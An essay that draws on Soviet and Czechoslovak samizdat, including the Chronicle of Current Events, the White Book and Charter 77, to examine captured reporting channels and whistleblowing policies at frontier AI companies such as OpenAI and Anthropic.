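# Soviet and Czechoslovak samizdat as a guide to whistleblowing at AI companies

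## Samizdat, Charter 77 and whistleblowing at AI companies

Samizdat, from the Russian for "self" and "publish", was uncensored writing that readers in the Soviet bloc copied and passed on. From the mid-1960s dissidents used it to record political trials, conditions in labour camps and other state abuses, because every official body that could have received a complaint answered to the authorities they were complaining about.

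Whistleblowing means disclosing a wrong or danger that one knows of from inside an organisation to people who may be able to act on it. An employee of a company that builds advanced AI may be in a position somewhat like the dissidents' if the employee notices a danger and the company responsible for it controls what happens to the report. The dissidents worked out ways to check, sign and publish information under that kind of control. Some of these may be useful to the employee, but others may not be, because a dissident risked prison in a country without independent courts, whereas an AI company can dismiss or sue its critics but has no police.

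### From banned poems to trial records

People were copying texts this way before the word "samizdat" existed. The University of Toronto scholar Ann Komaromi writes in the university libraries' *About Samizdat* that people were already copying out poems by Anna Akhmatova and Osip Mandelshtam before a regular system developed in the years after Stalin's death. The system needed only typewriters and carbon paper. A typist could make six copies at once, as Brown explains in *Underground News in the USSR* (2017), and the next reader would retype the text and make six more. If every recipient did the same, the third round alone would yield 216 copies.

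Most of what circulated this way was literature. The trial of the young poet Joseph Brodsky in Leningrad in 1964 helped to change that. The charge was "social parasitism", which meant having no regular job, and Brodsky answered that writing and translating poetry was his job. The journalist Frida Vigdorova took notes in the courtroom. In her *The trial of Joseph Brodsky, 18 February 1964*, the judge asks Brodsky who ranked him among the poets, and at one point orders Vigdorova to "Stop taking notes immediately!" The record continues past that order. It circulated in samizdat and was then published in several Western countries. The court sentenced Brodsky to five years of exile and hard labour, but the authorities cut the sentence short after eighteen months under international pressure.

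Vigdorova was an established Soviet journalist who had written for *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. In *Words on Trial*, Reich (2022) traces the style of the Brodsky transcript to her officially published articles on trials and disciplinary hearings, in which she did not hide her moral judgement. Later dissidents used transcripts more legalistically, to confront the state with violations of its own legal code.

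They soon had a larger case to work on. Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel had published satirical fiction abroad under pseudonyms. On 5 December 1965, demonstrators in Moscow called for the two writers to have an open trial and asked the authorities to respect the Soviet constitution. The Communist Party's leadership was preparing the trial at the same time. A file of the party Secretariat in the Bukovsky Archive includes a joint memorandum of 23 December from the chairman of the KGB (the security police) and the Procurator-General (the chief prosecutor). In February 1966 a Moscow court tried the writers for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda. Both refused to admit guilt. Sinyavsky was sentenced to seven years in a labour camp and Daniel to five.

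Alexander Ginzburg, who had worked as a lathe operator, a librarian and a nightwatchman, collected the documents of the case. In 1964 an official newspaper, *Evening Moscow*, had printed a letter over his signature that differed sharply from the one he wrote, according to the Chronicle's *The Trial of Alexander Ginzburg, July 1978* (2021 online edition). His collection became known as the White Book, apparently because the KGB called it that. The defendants' wives and their friends had circulated transcripts of the hearings, and Ginzburg placed the Soviet newspapers' account of each day in court next to that day's transcript. He also included letters that denounced the two writers. The book has 144 explanatory notes at the back, according to Claudia Pieralli's encyclopedia entry for Voci libere in URSS, *White Book on the Siniavskii-Daniėl’ case*. The Frankfurt edition of 1967 ran to 430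 pages, according to the Open Society Archives' *AS 201. White Book*.

Vigdorova's transcript is older, but the White Book was the first documentary collection on a political trial, a genre others took up at once. Ginzburg let the people it accused see the book. The Iofe Foundation's *Ginzburg Alexander Ilyich* records that in November and December 1966 it went to official Soviet bodies, and to cultural figures and publishers abroad. The KGB arrested him on 23 January 1967, and a year later a court sentenced him to five years in a labour camp. Pavel Litvinov, a physicist, then compiled a similar volume on Ginzburg's trial.

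That trial was also the main subject of the first issue of *A Chronicle of Current Events* (the Chronicle), a typed bulletin of human rights violations that the poet and translator Natalya Gorbanevskaya started in Moscow in April 1968. The last issue to circulate is dated 30 June 1982. *Samizdat, Dec ’68* (1968), the Chronicle's survey of the samizdat circulating at the end of its first year, found no major new work of prose, but a regular flow of open letters, speeches and news items. It concluded that samizdat "has begun to carry out the functions of a newspaper".

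The Czechoslovak movement came later. Charter 77, a declaration dated 1 January 1977 and first signed by about 240 people, called on the state to keep its own human rights commitments. The name also refers to the civic initiative that formed around the text. In April 1978 some signatories founded VONS, the Committee for the Defence of the Unjustly Prosecuted, to document individual cases.

### What employees of AI developers may see first

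Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing their models and for the safeguards they require before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the three kinds of dangerous capability that Microsoft's framework tracks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; and advanced autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. The people who test for these capabilities know the results before anyone outside the company does.

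Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only the people who helped create a model have both the information and the expertise to recognise its risks. In their hypothetical case, a company trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine internal test then reveals that a user who made some effort to get round its restrictions could have the model plan and carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The company, under pressure to release the model, adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to defeat, and it misrepresents the test results in public.

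It is unclear whether the company in this story has broken any law. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but an employee who went to a government agency beforehand could not count on protection. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish the person who made it. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025, California's statute, the most important one for staff at these companies, covered only reports of law-breaking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the models.

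The employee could use an internal channel, which keeps the complaint inside the company. Microsoft tells its staff that they can report concerns about the framework anonymously and without retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the company at 75% for a strong speak-up culture, but the only evidence it quotes is Microsoft's own statement. Such a promise is better than none, but it doesn't show outsiders what happened to people who used the channel. The alternative is outside disclosure, to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public.

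### Who was an insider

An insider here means a person who knows of a wrong or danger through work in, or confinement by, the institution responsible for it. The definition covers prisoners as well as employees because the Soviet record depends so heavily on prisoners.

Most of the Chronicle's editors were not insiders. Brown notes that several were natural scientists, and they did not work for the courts, camps and psychiatric hospitals that the Chronicle covered. Even "editor" may be too strong a word. Mark Hopkins interviewed participants for a 1983 history of the Chronicle. *Hopkins, Vol. 6 "The Network"* (2011), a reader's notes on the book, includes extracts describing compilers who had little say over what reached them and put it into readable order. A few became insiders later because they were punished, including Gorbanevskaya, who spent much of 1970 to 1972 in psychiatric confinement.

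Their sources were closer to the events. Ginzburg told Hopkins that in the three months before a man's release, other prisoners gave him information to carry out, until he felt like a "stuffed duck". Wives and friends brought news back from visits to the camps, sometimes after bribing a guard to let a note through. Friends of defendants who got into a courtroom took notes, which identified them to the KGB. Some professionals also contributed. For instance, the speeches of two defence lawyers at Ginzburg's trial circulated in samizdat.

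The prisoner resembles an AI company employee in having direct knowledge of what goes on inside, but in little else. A prisoner did not choose the institution, had no salary worth protecting and rarely saw its files, though Ginzburg did get a copy of the camp rules smuggled out. An AI employee may have helped build the thing that now seems dangerous, may own shares in the company, and can probably open the test results. Their reports also differ. Prisoners described things that had already happened to them and the people around them. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example has a document (the test results) and can testify about how managers responded, but the main claim, that an attack with the model would be devastating, is a judgement about the future.

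Courtroom note-takers are a poorer match, since AI companies do not decide on releases in hearings that a determined friend might get into. The bribed guard did work for the institution, but helped with the note for money.

Among samizdat writers, Andrei Sakharov comes closest to a whistleblower at an AI company. He had helped to develop the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and his 1968 samizdat essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom*, warned the public that thermonuclear destruction was among the main dangers facing the world. But the essay was an argument about world affairs and did not report any particular failure inside the weapons programme. Sakharov is therefore a good model for an AI researcher who publishes a general warning, but a less good one for somebody who has a test result that the company has misdescribed.

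The counterparts of the Chronicle's editors are the journalists, lawyers and non-profit organisations that receive disclosures from AI company employees. Much of what the editors learned about handling evidence applies directly to these recipients and only indirectly to the employees.

### The analogy and its largest weakness

The case for learning from the dissidents is an argument by analogy, with three premises:

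1. The party complained of controls the reporting channel, because it controls whoever receives, investigates or finally judges the complaint. (Such a channel is "captured".)
2. The dissidents' methods worked under those conditions.
3. Whatever made the methods work there is also present at AI companies.

If all three hold, an AI employee facing a captured channel has reason to use the same methods.

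The largest difference between the two cases, and one that bears directly on capture, is that Czechoslovakia was a police state. When three of the Charter's supporters set out by car on 6 January 1977 to deliver the text to the Federal Assembly, the country's parliament, the secret police surrounded the car, seized the papers and detained them. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2007) show that the police had interrogated 251 people by about the start of April. They also include a legal opinion of 14 January in which the Prosecutor General and the head of the Supreme Court, among others, found that the Charter broke the laws on subversion and sedition. A signatory who appealed against a conviction would therefore have faced a court whose head had already endorsed the accusation.

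An AI company is a private employer, and it can make leaving expensive. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company, or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements. But no AI company appoints the judges who would hear a dispute over such a contract, and none can stop a newspaper from printing a story. Its control may not extend beyond the company itself, and an employee who can reach an independent regulator has much less need for methods designed for people who could not.

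But the law also protects the company. Bullock and Arnold accept that AI developers have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets and that too broad a whistleblower law could let a disgruntled employee hand them to a competitor. The Soviet state had no comparable claim to keep the transcript of a supposedly public trial from its citizens. The AI employee's ethical problem is therefore harder in this respect, although the personal risk is far smaller.

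Capture was also incomplete in the Soviet Union. The Chronicle's 1968 survey mentions two schoolteachers, Yury Aikhenvald and Valeria Gerlina, who lost their jobs after signing a letter about Ginzburg's trial. The dismissals were so plainly illegal that a court made the school take them back. So it seems better to ask how far a channel is captured, and at which stage, than to sort channels into free and captured.

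Whether the methods "worked" also depends on the goal, since a method may produce accurate reports, get them believed or change what the authorities do without achieving all three. Broadcasters at Radio Liberty, the American-funded station that read samizdat back to Soviet listeners, regarded the Chronicle as extremely reliable. But Corti's *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat* recounts that some Western experts accepted the official Soviet line that samizdat was fabricated or at best untrustworthy. A Moscow correspondent of the *New York Times* at first turned down Sakharov's essay as a forgery. The KGB eventually shut the Chronicle down.

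The third premise is the most doubtful. An AI employee could do roughly what Ginzburg did and put the company's public statement next to the internal test result. Readers of the White Book needed no special training to see where a newspaper had misreported an exchange in court. But readers of the AI employee's disclosure would need an expert to judge whether a model's plan for a cyberattack would succeed, and the expert might need access to the model.

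## When an internal reporting channel is captured

The party complained of can take control of a reporting channel at more than one point. Four questions help to find where:

1. Who receives the report?
2. Who investigates it?
3. Who decides what to do about it?
4. Can anyone independent review that decision?

A channel is fully captured if the accused party, or someone who depends on that party, receives, investigates and decides complaints, and nobody independent can review the result. Most channels are captured only in part. For example, a company's lawyers might investigate a complaint honestly, but a manager might ignore their findings. Independent review matters most because a reviewer who can see the whole file can correct a bad investigation or a bad decision, while an honest person who only receives the complaint can do little about either.

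A channel can serve employees badly without being captured. It may be slow because it has too few staff, yet still give every complaint a fair hearing. Employees may distrust an honest channel because of a rumour, or trust a captured one because nobody has warned them. A channel may also lack protection against retaliation, so that a manager can sack someone whose complaint an investigator has upheld. These faults need different remedies, since hiring more staff would fix a slow channel but would only speed up the rejection of complaints in a captured one.

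### Complaints in the Soviet Union

The Soviet state invited complaints, and the Communist Party's Central Committee alone received 671,600 letters in 1980 (White, 1983, *Political Communications in the USSR*). Officials had to deal with each complaint within a fixed period, and citizens could appeal to a higher body. The law forbade officials to send a complaint to the person or body it accused, and the 1977 constitution prohibited persecution for criticism.

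On paper, the system did well on all four questions. White found that it could correct particular abuses fairly readily, but that officials and managers victimised critics so often that people were unlikely to come forward with well-founded criticism. A carpenter called Dolgov reported that executives at his oil-processing factory were paying wages to workers who did not exist. The factory's party organisation expelled him as a troublemaker and the directors began to persecute him. Outside inspectors confirmed his report, but he got justice only after a national newspaper took up his case.

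A complainant's fate could depend on how far up the capture went. Harrison (2008), in *Whistleblower or Troublemaker?*, reconstructs the case of a pensioner named Nikolaenko, who wrote to newspapers in the 1950s about abuses on a collective farm in Uzbekistan. In March 1958 an editor passed one of his letters to the local prosecutor, who filed it and forgot about it. Two months later the same prosecutor charged Nikolaenko with planning to murder the officials he had criticised. A local KGB officer had collected the statements against him. But the farm's allies did not control everyone whose cooperation they needed. A court outside the area twice threw the case out, psychiatrists in Tashkent found Nikolaenko sane, and in 1959 an investigator from Moscow upheld his complaints.

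Harrison thinks Moscow helped Nikolaenko because his enemies were also cheating Moscow. Local leaders had won state decorations by under-reporting the land they had planted with cotton, which made their yield per acre look higher. Moscow had received anonymous complaints about this before, but officials there sent them back to Uzbekistan for investigation. The complaints ended up with the committee whose secretary had helped to falsify the figures, and the committee filed them away.

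Harrison also gives figures that the scholar Nicholas Lampert gathered from 70 complaints in the Soviet national press between 1979 and 1983. Of the 80 people accused, 64 were penalised, but 39 of the 66 complainants were victimised too. Editors chose which cases to print, often after a complainant had failed locally, so the proportions aren't typical. Even so, it appears that a complaint could succeed without protecting the person who made it, which is a separate problem from capture.

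### Vladimir Klebanov

Vladimir Klebanov never found an official outside his opponents' control. He was a shift foreman at a coal mine in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. In 1977 he told foreign correspondents that miners had to work 12-hour shifts instead of six-hour ones to meet the production plan, and that tired men had accidents. He said that his mine alone had 12 to 15 deaths a year and 600 to 700 injuries (Shipler 1977, *New York Times*). He also said that officials tried to keep the casualties secret.

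Klebanov began to protest in 1958, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Klebanov, Volodymyr Oleksandrovych*, and managers repeatedly dismissed him or moved him to other jobs. The Chronicle's *Miscellaneous Reports, March 1978* dates his defence of the miners from 1965. According to both, the authorities arrested him in 1968 for spreading false statements that defamed the Soviet system, a court in Donetsk declared him mentally unfit that same month, and he spent about five years in psychiatric hospitals with a diagnosis of paranoia.

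Nobody would give him a job when he came out in 1973. He went to Moscow and wrote about thirty letters to the highest state bodies, asking for his job back and compensation. In the reception rooms of the Central Committee, the prosecutor's office and the Supreme Soviet (the Soviet parliament), he met other people whose complaints had failed. One was a waitress from Volgograd who had lost her job after complaining that her superiors stole crockery. Another was an engineer from Yerevan whose employers had demoted him for reporting payments for work nobody had done. The workers told reporters that a hundred or more people came to these rooms every day with similar grievances. They began to petition together but still got no answer.

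Amnesty International's *Chronicle of Current Events* (1978), an English edition of the Chronicle's issue 48, contains a letter from Leonid Shcharansky, another visitor to the Supreme Soviet's reception rooms. In December 1977 he asked there whether any decree allowed investigators to hold his brother, the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, beyond the legal limit of nine months. The official suggested that he try the prosecutors, whose authority to extend the detention had already run out. Leonid left a written complaint, heard nothing and wrote to the Supreme Soviet again because, he explained, "there is nowhere else I can complain to."

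Soviet trade unions, where a miner might have been expected to take a safety complaint, belonged to the same system as the managers. The Chronicle's *Miscellaneous Reports, May 1978* describes a factory whose union committee approved the dismissal of an employee named Tyulkov after he publicly renounced party discipline. Mikhail Kukobaka, a loader who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital, wrote to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in February 1978 that the state union covered up the authorities' abuses.

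Klebanov and his fellow petitioners decided to set up their own union, which the Chronicle reports they announced at a press conference in Moscow on 25 November 1977. According to the Kharkiv group's biography, they presented an open letter on that date and announced the union in January. They did not regard themselves as dissidents, and soon after the first press conference 20 or 30 of them asked to see the KGB to explain that they were not opposing the Soviet regime. The KGB promised that officials would deal with all their problems if they stopped giving press conferences, which means that, if the offer was sincere, somebody could have settled their claims earlier.

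On 19 December police detained Klebanov and put him in a Moscow psychiatric hospital. He was out by the end of the month, held two more press conferences, and asked the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, to register the union. More than 200 people joined. On 7 February 1978 police detained him again, and the union collapsed once he and his two closest helpers were in custody. In May a court declared him mentally unfit in his absence. He remained under psychiatric confinement, with interruptions, until the end of 1987. The Supreme Court of Soviet Ukraine cleared him completely in August 1988.

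All four answers went against Klebanov. The mine's managers received his original complaints and decided to punish him. Higher offices received his petitions, but neither the Chronicle nor the Kharkiv biography mentions anyone inspecting the mine. Officials investigated Klebanov instead, and the courts that might have reviewed his treatment ruled on his sanity, so no court ruled on the accident figures.

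The comparison with Nikolaenko suggests why. Nikolaenko complained about abuses by local managers and officials. The investigator from Moscow found that some of them had also falsified their cotton figures, so Moscow gained by taking his side. Klebanov blamed the production plan, which higher officials had reason to protect. The same office in Moscow may therefore have been an independent reviewer of one complaint and part of the accused party in another.

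The casualty figures rest on Klebanov's testimony. The outline of his detention is much better documented, since the Chronicle recorded it within weeks and Shipler reported the December arrest the day after it happened. Amnesty considered the Chronicle authentic and reliable, although Amnesty could not vouch for every item.

The only independent review came from abroad, and it examined Soviet labour law. Two international union federations complained to the ILO that the law violated the convention on freedom of association, which the USSR had ratified in 1956. The ILO's experts essentially agreed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow faces double embarrassment at ILO meeting in Geneva*. They called for an amendment that would let independent unions form, but they had no power to open the mine's accident records or discharge a patient.

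### OpenAI's policy

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. It replaced that three-page policy with a much longer one on 12 January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has one procedure for misconduct, meaning breaches of law or company policy, and another for "AI Safety Concerns", meaning risks of harm from the company's products.

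| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports | Colleagues and managers in the normal course of work; otherwise Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who investigates | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance reviews it with experts on the subject |
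| Who decides | The investigator agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager" | Compliance, or the leaders to whom it escalates the concern |
| Who can review the decision | No appeal procedure; OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee | No appeal procedure; Compliance may escalate to the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case knows that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks are weak and that the company has misrepresented its test results. OpenAI lists "insufficient mitigations" for known risks as an example of a safety concern. Compliance, the department that runs the Integrity Line, would discuss such a report with experts to find out whether the right people were making the decision "based on sufficient information". It could close the matter if it thought they were. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

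Such a review would be useful if the executives had not been told how weak the safeguards were. But if they had been told and wanted to release the model anyway, compliance could correctly conclude that the proper people had made an informed decision, without addressing the employee's complaint that the decision was dangerous.

The employee might do better to report the misrepresented results as misconduct, because an investigator would then have to gather documents and interview people. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern. How a report is handled may therefore depend on whether the breach looks intentional, which company staff would judge before anyone had investigated.

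The Audit Committee is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests. Its members are directors, who oversee the managers, so it could provide some independence. But the 2026 text says only that OpenAI "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious an allegation is, and OpenAI does not include the committee in the list of recipients it offers employees. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) went further by referring to a process for taking certain categories of concern directly to the committee, though the change may be no more than redrafting.

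OpenAI also tells its staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority without warning the company first, and that it will not tolerate retaliation for doing so in good faith. This puts them in a very different position from Klebanov, because even if every stage of the internal procedure were captured, they could still report outside the company, within the limits of the laws that provide for reporting to government.

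The most detailed outside assessment comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI employees and campaigns for companies to publish these policies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new text the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and finds that OpenAI has at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the earlier version. OpenAI now promises to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Compliance has also taken over a coordinating role, which eases AIWI's earlier worry that the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, had too much control.

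AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, HR and the executives. It found no way for an employee to appeal an outcome, no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, and no information about how OpenAI monitors the system. It also doubts that the promise not to retaliate legally binds OpenAI to more than statutes already require. AIWI calls its assessment preliminary and accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down, but an employee deciding whether to report a senior executive would still have to guess whether it does.

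### Anthropic and the other developers

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. It had not published its policies for other misconduct. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that an employee can report anonymously through a tool called NAVEX. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if it concerns that officer's conduct.

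Bypassing the officer for such complaints is sensible, and it satisfies the old Soviet rule against forwarding a complaint to the accused. But both recipients are senior figures in the company, so a report that the leadership as a whole had decided to ignore the framework would still go to one of the leaders. Anthropic also commits to monitoring the policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI says Anthropic is the first frontier developer to do so publicly. The external reviews could provide much of the missing independence if the reviewers can read individual complaints and publish their findings, but Anthropic had not said whether they could.

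For most other companies, even the first question is hard for outsiders to answer. In a survey for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI replied that it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the institute also asked who has primary responsibility for overseeing the whistleblowing function. The answer matters because a complainant would have very different chances with a board committee than with an executive.

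The institute's scores are less informative about capture. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports the institute's January 2026 index scores for one indicator, whether a company has made clear that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection, though their internal practice might be better or worse than their scores suggest. A company could also score 10 and still let an accused executive decide the complaint.

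### Whether employees know and trust the channels

There is very little evidence about captured reporting channels at AI companies. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) cites an anonymous survey in which AI employees either did not know of channels for reporting concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. The paper gives no number of respondents and no percentages, so the survey shows that some employees are in this position, but not how many. Karl Koch, a co-author, also leads AIWI, which campaigns on the subject.

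Wilson and colleagues quote one employee who expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought that an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel if one existed. Neither comment shows that a reporting channel had been captured. The first employee described a lack of protection, and the second believed that no such channel existed. If a company has such a channel, it could correct that belief by telling its staff about it.

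### The case for reporting inside

OpenAI encourages employees to raise safety concerns during ordinary work because judging those concerns takes a lot of context. This is a reasonable argument. An engineer who sees an alarming test result may not know that another team has already fixed the fault. A colleague could settle the question in an afternoon, but a regulator would first have to learn how the test worked. Wilson and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, agree that a company is more likely to correct course early if it can do so without the financial and reputational damage of public disclosure.

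OpenAI (2026) forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, citing its technology's implications for US national security. A full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Wilson and colleagues reply that a safety test's finding, such as a substantial risk, may not be a trade secret, and that an employee can show secret evidence to the authorities in private.

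The case for reporting internally is strongest when the people in charge don't know about the problem. AIWI advises insiders to consider how likely that is. If senior managers are unaware and would want to know, a report may succeed even through a channel with no independence, because nobody with the power to suppress it wants to. Nikolaenko's complaints succeeded for much the same reason. If the managers already know and have decided to go ahead, the same channel delivers the report to the people who made that decision.

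Reporting internally may also be riskier for the employee. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. Insiders had reported internally first in 75% of successful cases in 2021, but people who had done so made up 95% of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. These figures only suggest a higher risk, because they describe different groups and neither is specific to AI companies. If they described the same group, those who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. Some gap is to be expected, because an employer cannot punish somebody for a report it has not heard about. AIWI advises consulting an independent lawyer before reporting a high-stakes concern internally.

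### What would show that a channel is not captured

A published policy is weak evidence that a reporting channel works, since Soviet law had deadlines, appeals and a ban on persecuting critics. AIWI wants companies to also publish how often employees use their channels and what comes of the reports, which it calls "Level 2" transparency. It suggests indicators such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the complainants were. Anthropic has informally shared some information about how its channel is used in a review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but AIWI found no AI company that regularly published such figures.

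Totals could mislead, however. A year with no reports might mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to complain. A company could also deal fairly with a hundred complaints about expenses and harassment while suppressing the one that threatened a product launch. It would be more informative to separate the figures by subject and by the seniority of the accused, and to record what happened to both sides, as Lampert did for Soviet complainants. The best evidence would be a case in which an employee's report led the company to delay a release or overrule a senior executive when doing nothing would have been cheaper.

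Such cases may be rare, and a small company could not describe one without identifying the employee. An outside reviewer could avoid this problem by reading a sample of the files in confidence, including those the company closed without escalating, and publishing a judgement on how the company handled them. The reviewer would need to choose the sample, because the company could otherwise leave out an important complaint.

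## Compiling and checking evidence without an institution

The Chronicle's editors had to compile their record from outside the Soviet courts and labour camps. They had no right to see official papers and no postal address where witnesses could write to them. Nor could anyone else read the court or camp files in confidence and publish a judgement on them.

The Chronicle's editors kept up this work for about fifteen years. According to the Chronicle website's *The “Chronicle” in Russian*, the KGB confiscated issue 59 in the last stages of preparation and issue 65 never circulated, so 63 issues reached readers. Issues grew from 51 pages in 1972 to 182 in 1978, according to the website's introduction, *About (2026)*. The Chronicle covered 424 political trials, in which the courts convicted 753 people and acquitted nobody. The authorities declared another 164 people insane and sent them for compulsory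 psychiatric treatment. These totals are minimums because they include only the cases the editors heard about.

### How news reached the editors

In *Human Rights Year continues, Dec 1968*, the Chronicle's editors told readers how to send them information: "Simply tell it to the person from whom you received the Chronicle." That person would tell whoever had given them their copy, and so on back to the editors. The editors warned readers not to trace the chain themselves, because others would take them for police informers.

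Suppose a reader in Odessa learns that the KGB has searched a neighbour's flat. She tells the friend who lent her the Chronicle, he tells the colleague who lent it to him, and two or three people later the news reaches an editor in Moscow. She never learns who the editor is, and her own name may not reach Moscow either. If the police arrest somebody in the middle, that person can identify only the people on either side. Once news from the camps got out, it travelled the same way, according to the Kharkiv group's *A Chronicle of Current Events*.

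This protected people but made reports somewhat less accurate. An editor could judge the honesty of whoever brought the news, but that person might be repeating something that three others had repeated before. A date could change on the way, or somebody could leave out a "probably". An editor with doubts could presumably send a question back along the chain.

Some of the material was in writing, which made it easier to check. An editor can compare one prisoner's letter with another's and go back to the exact words, which is impossible with a story passed on by word of mouth. When investigators searched Sergei Kovalyov, a biologist and one of the Chronicle's editors, they took letters from camps, lists of convicted people, and papers about arrests and trials. Handwriting examiners attributed notes on several of the papers to him. The prosecution later produced tables comparing the seized papers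 with what the Chronicle had printed.

The Kharkiv group writes that the editors verified all the facts as far as they could, which was often not very far. A note to the English edition of *Chronicle’s reliability & accuracy, ’69* points out that the editors could look up very few of the names, dates and facts. To check most items, they must have had to find a second person who knew about them.

When the editors were still unsure of a report, they told the reader. In issue 7, dated April 1969, they promised to indicate when a report was based on rumour and asked readers to be careful about what they sent in. A marked rumour is still useful because somebody who knows more may confirm or deny it. If it turns out to be false, readers have less reason to doubt the reports presented as certain.

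The editors also tried to write plainly. In issue 5 they said they aimed for a calm, restrained tone and either avoided value judgements or referred to those made by other samizdat authors. They did not guarantee success, because the material provoked strong feelings. John Crowfoot, who edits the Chronicle's English-language website, told Journalism Is Not a Crime that the scientists among them wanted no pathos "even if the subject was tragic". Plain language also made the reports easier to test. Prison records could refute a report that guards put a named man in a punishment cell on a given date, but not a claim that the prison was inhuman.

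They sometimes made mistakes. In their report of Kovalyov's own trial, for example, they called the accusations that police used to detain three of his friends "ridiculous" without saying what the accusations were.

### Corrections

The Chronicle printed corrections from its second issue onwards. In *Corrections & Additions, No 1, June ’68*, the editors corrected a convicted man's name from Vladimir Ogurtsov to Igor Ogurtsov. They admitted that a sentence about the physical evidence at Ginzburg's trial had been misleading, and listed what the searches had found.

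Some mistakes could have damaged a person's reputation. The editors had reported that Lev Skvortsov took part in the expert linguistic assessment for the case against Sinyavsky and Daniel. Six months later, *Corrections* (1968) withdrew this and named Kostomarov instead. The editors had also reported that the KGB summoned a policeman for interrogation between his two reports about a demonstration on Red Square. They corrected this to say that the procurator's office had summoned him. The change made the KGB look slightly better, so editors who cared only about a story's effect would have had no reason to print it.

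The *Chronicle* was still printing corrections a decade later. In March 1978 the editors withdrew a statement that a man called Lepekhin had been a defendant in an earlier political trial. According to the notice in *Corrections to previous issues*, he had never been on trial. That error had stood for about three and a half months. In another case the editors took most of a year to correct the article of the criminal code under which a court had sentenced a witness.

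A long list of corrections can mean that the editors were careless or that they were honest, but the kinds of mistake give some indication of which. Most of the mistakes listed in *Additions & Corrections, March ’76* concern details of real events. For example, the Chronicle had given a sentence of two and a half years as three, dated a letter to the wrong year, and wrongly reported that a prisoner had been moved. None of the corrections withdraws a report of an arrest or a trial as invented.

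Someone who read issue 47 in a borrowed copy might never see a correction in issue 48, and the editors could do little about this.

### Errors from retyping

Copying introduced further mistakes that the editors never saw. A typist usually made six copies at a time, and each further round of retyping gave more occasions for error. (The singer Alexander Galich claimed only four copies for an Erika, an East German typewriter, but Alexander Podrabinek, a dissident with long experience of the machine, said that it could make six carbons.)

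If a typist garbles any given name 2% of the time and nobody downstream corrects it, the errors build up. The 2% is an invented figure, used only for illustration.

| Round | Typings | Copies made | Chance that a given name is right in one of these copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 98% |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 96% |
| 3 | 36 | 216 | 94% |

The last figure is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.94. In a typical third-round copy of an issue with 500 names, about 29 names would be wrong.

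Different copies would have different mistakes. If the first typist misspelled a name, all 216 third-round copies would have the mistake. A slip in one of the second-round typings would affect 36 of them, and a slip in the third round would affect only six, because the carbons reproduce whatever the typist hits. Somebody who compared two copies from different branches could find many of the later errors, but not the first typist's.

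The editors warned in issue 7 that mistakes in names, dates and numbers multiplied as people repeatedly retyped the Chronicle, and that readers could not correct them from the context as they could other misprints. If a typist changed a prisoner's sentence from five years to six, for example, the new figure would be just as plausible as the old one.

The real error rate may have been lower than 2%. According to the note to the English edition, when two copies of the same issue reached the West, they differed only in spelling. But these copies may have come from people close to the editors, according to the same note, and so have been retyped only a few times. A reader in a provincial town could have had a much less accurate copy.

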